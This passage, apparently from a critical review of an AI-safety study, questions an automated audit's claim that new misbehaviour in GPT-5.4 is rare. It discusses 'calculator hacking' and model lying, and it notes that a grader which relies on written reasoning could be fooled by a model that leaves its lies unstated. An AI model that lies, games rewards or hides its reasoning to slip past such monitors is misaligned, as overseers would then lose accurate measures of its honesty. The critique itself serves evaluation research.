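Williams and colleagues also searched for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and concluded that none occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 conversations. That conclusion assumes that their automated audit finds any kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The main evidence for this is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but calculator hacking was fairly common, so this doesn't show that the audit would find much rarer misbehaviour.

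Finally, the same grader produces both the forecast and the result used to check it. If it misses half of a model's lies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. For many kinds of dishonesty, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning to tell a lie from an honest mistake. If a new model didn't write down such reasoning, both the forecast and the measured rate could fall even though it lied as often as earlier models.
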